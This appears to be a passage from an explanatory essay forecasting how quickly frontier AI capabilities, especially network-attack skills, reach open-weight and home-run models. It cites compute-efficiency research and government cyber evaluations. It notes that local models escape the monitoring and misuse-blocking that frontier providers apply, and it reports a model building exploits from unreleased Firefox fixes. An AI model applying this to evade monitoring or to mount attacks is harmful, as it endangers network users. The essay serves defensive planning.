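Buyers use these dates to decide when to buy a machine. Governments and security teams use them to estimate how long they have to prepare before a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, reaches home computers. While only frontier models have the ability, their owners can monitor users and block misuse. Once anyone can run a similar model at home, nobody can monitor its users or block misuse.

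Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why such abilities spread. They define compute investment efficiency as the performance a developer gets for a given amount of money spent on training compute. It rises as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 but $5 in 2021, a nearly fourfold drop each year on average.

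Higher efficiency has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance, which also helps the biggest spenders. In their model, large investors therefore reach each new ability first, followed by smaller companies and then individuals, by which time the large investors have newer abilities.

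The model can give a rough number. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year and a leader spends R times as much as a follower, the follower reaches the same performance

ln R / ln g

years later, provided that both budgets stay constant. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that chips double in performance per dollar about every two years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, g is about 4.2. Meta used about 2 percent as much compute for Llama 3 8B as for its largest model, so R is 50 and the delay is 2.7 years. The measured lag for a gaming card is about a year.

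Part of the reason is that developers of small models distil from stronger models instead of starting from scratch, and users of open-weight models don't pay for any training. Pilz and colleagues discuss the release of parameters as a separate, irreversible way for abilities to spread. They also note that smaller developers catch up completely on tasks with a *performance ceiling*, beyond which more ability isn't useful.

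In cybersecurity, the best-studied risky ability, the leading open-weight models of any size lag the frontier by about half a year, according to both Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's tests, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, included 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated attacks on whole networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. On a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. In 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months.

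AISI calls this gap "preparation time" and warns that it may not hold for the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. In the table of waits above, o1 was the big jump of its time, and card owners waited 14 months to match it, longer than for o1-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro. A large jump may therefore give defenders some extra time, but one example is weak evidence for that.

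For most attackers, the open-weight date matters more than the gaming-card date, because they can rent a server. The preparation time for Fable 5.2's cyber abilities would then end around May or June 2027 rather than in spring 2028. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. An attacker who can spend that much doesn't need a model that fits on a gaming card.

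The date when a capability can run locally matters for misuse that would be exposed on rented servers, or that has to run cheaply on many machines. Ord points out that a person who needs only a few good answers can get them from a weaker model by using more inference compute on each one. A gaming card could supply that compute by running for days.

A security planner should use the early end of a forecast range, while someone deciding when to buy a computer can use the middle. Being ready six months early costs some money, but being six months late could mean attackers have the capability before defences are in place. The planner should also count from the day defenders first get access to the frontier model, and subtract the time needed to find out what it can do.

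Pilz and colleagues suggest using that time to share information about dangerous abilities and to build defences with the strongest models, which large developers get first. A model that finds software flaws can help fix them before weaker models find them. They doubt that this works in every field. In biotechnology, for example, even a much better model may not quickly find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped design, so they argue that governments should be ready to restrict such abilities early.

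Some defences take longer to put in place than any of these lags. solresol expects models in the class of Claude Mythos to run on consumer graphics cards in 2028, or 2029 at the latest, and thinks internet providers will have to replace their customers' routers because nothing built before 2026 will be safe. If replacing them takes three years, a provider that waits until an open-weight model has the ability will start too late.
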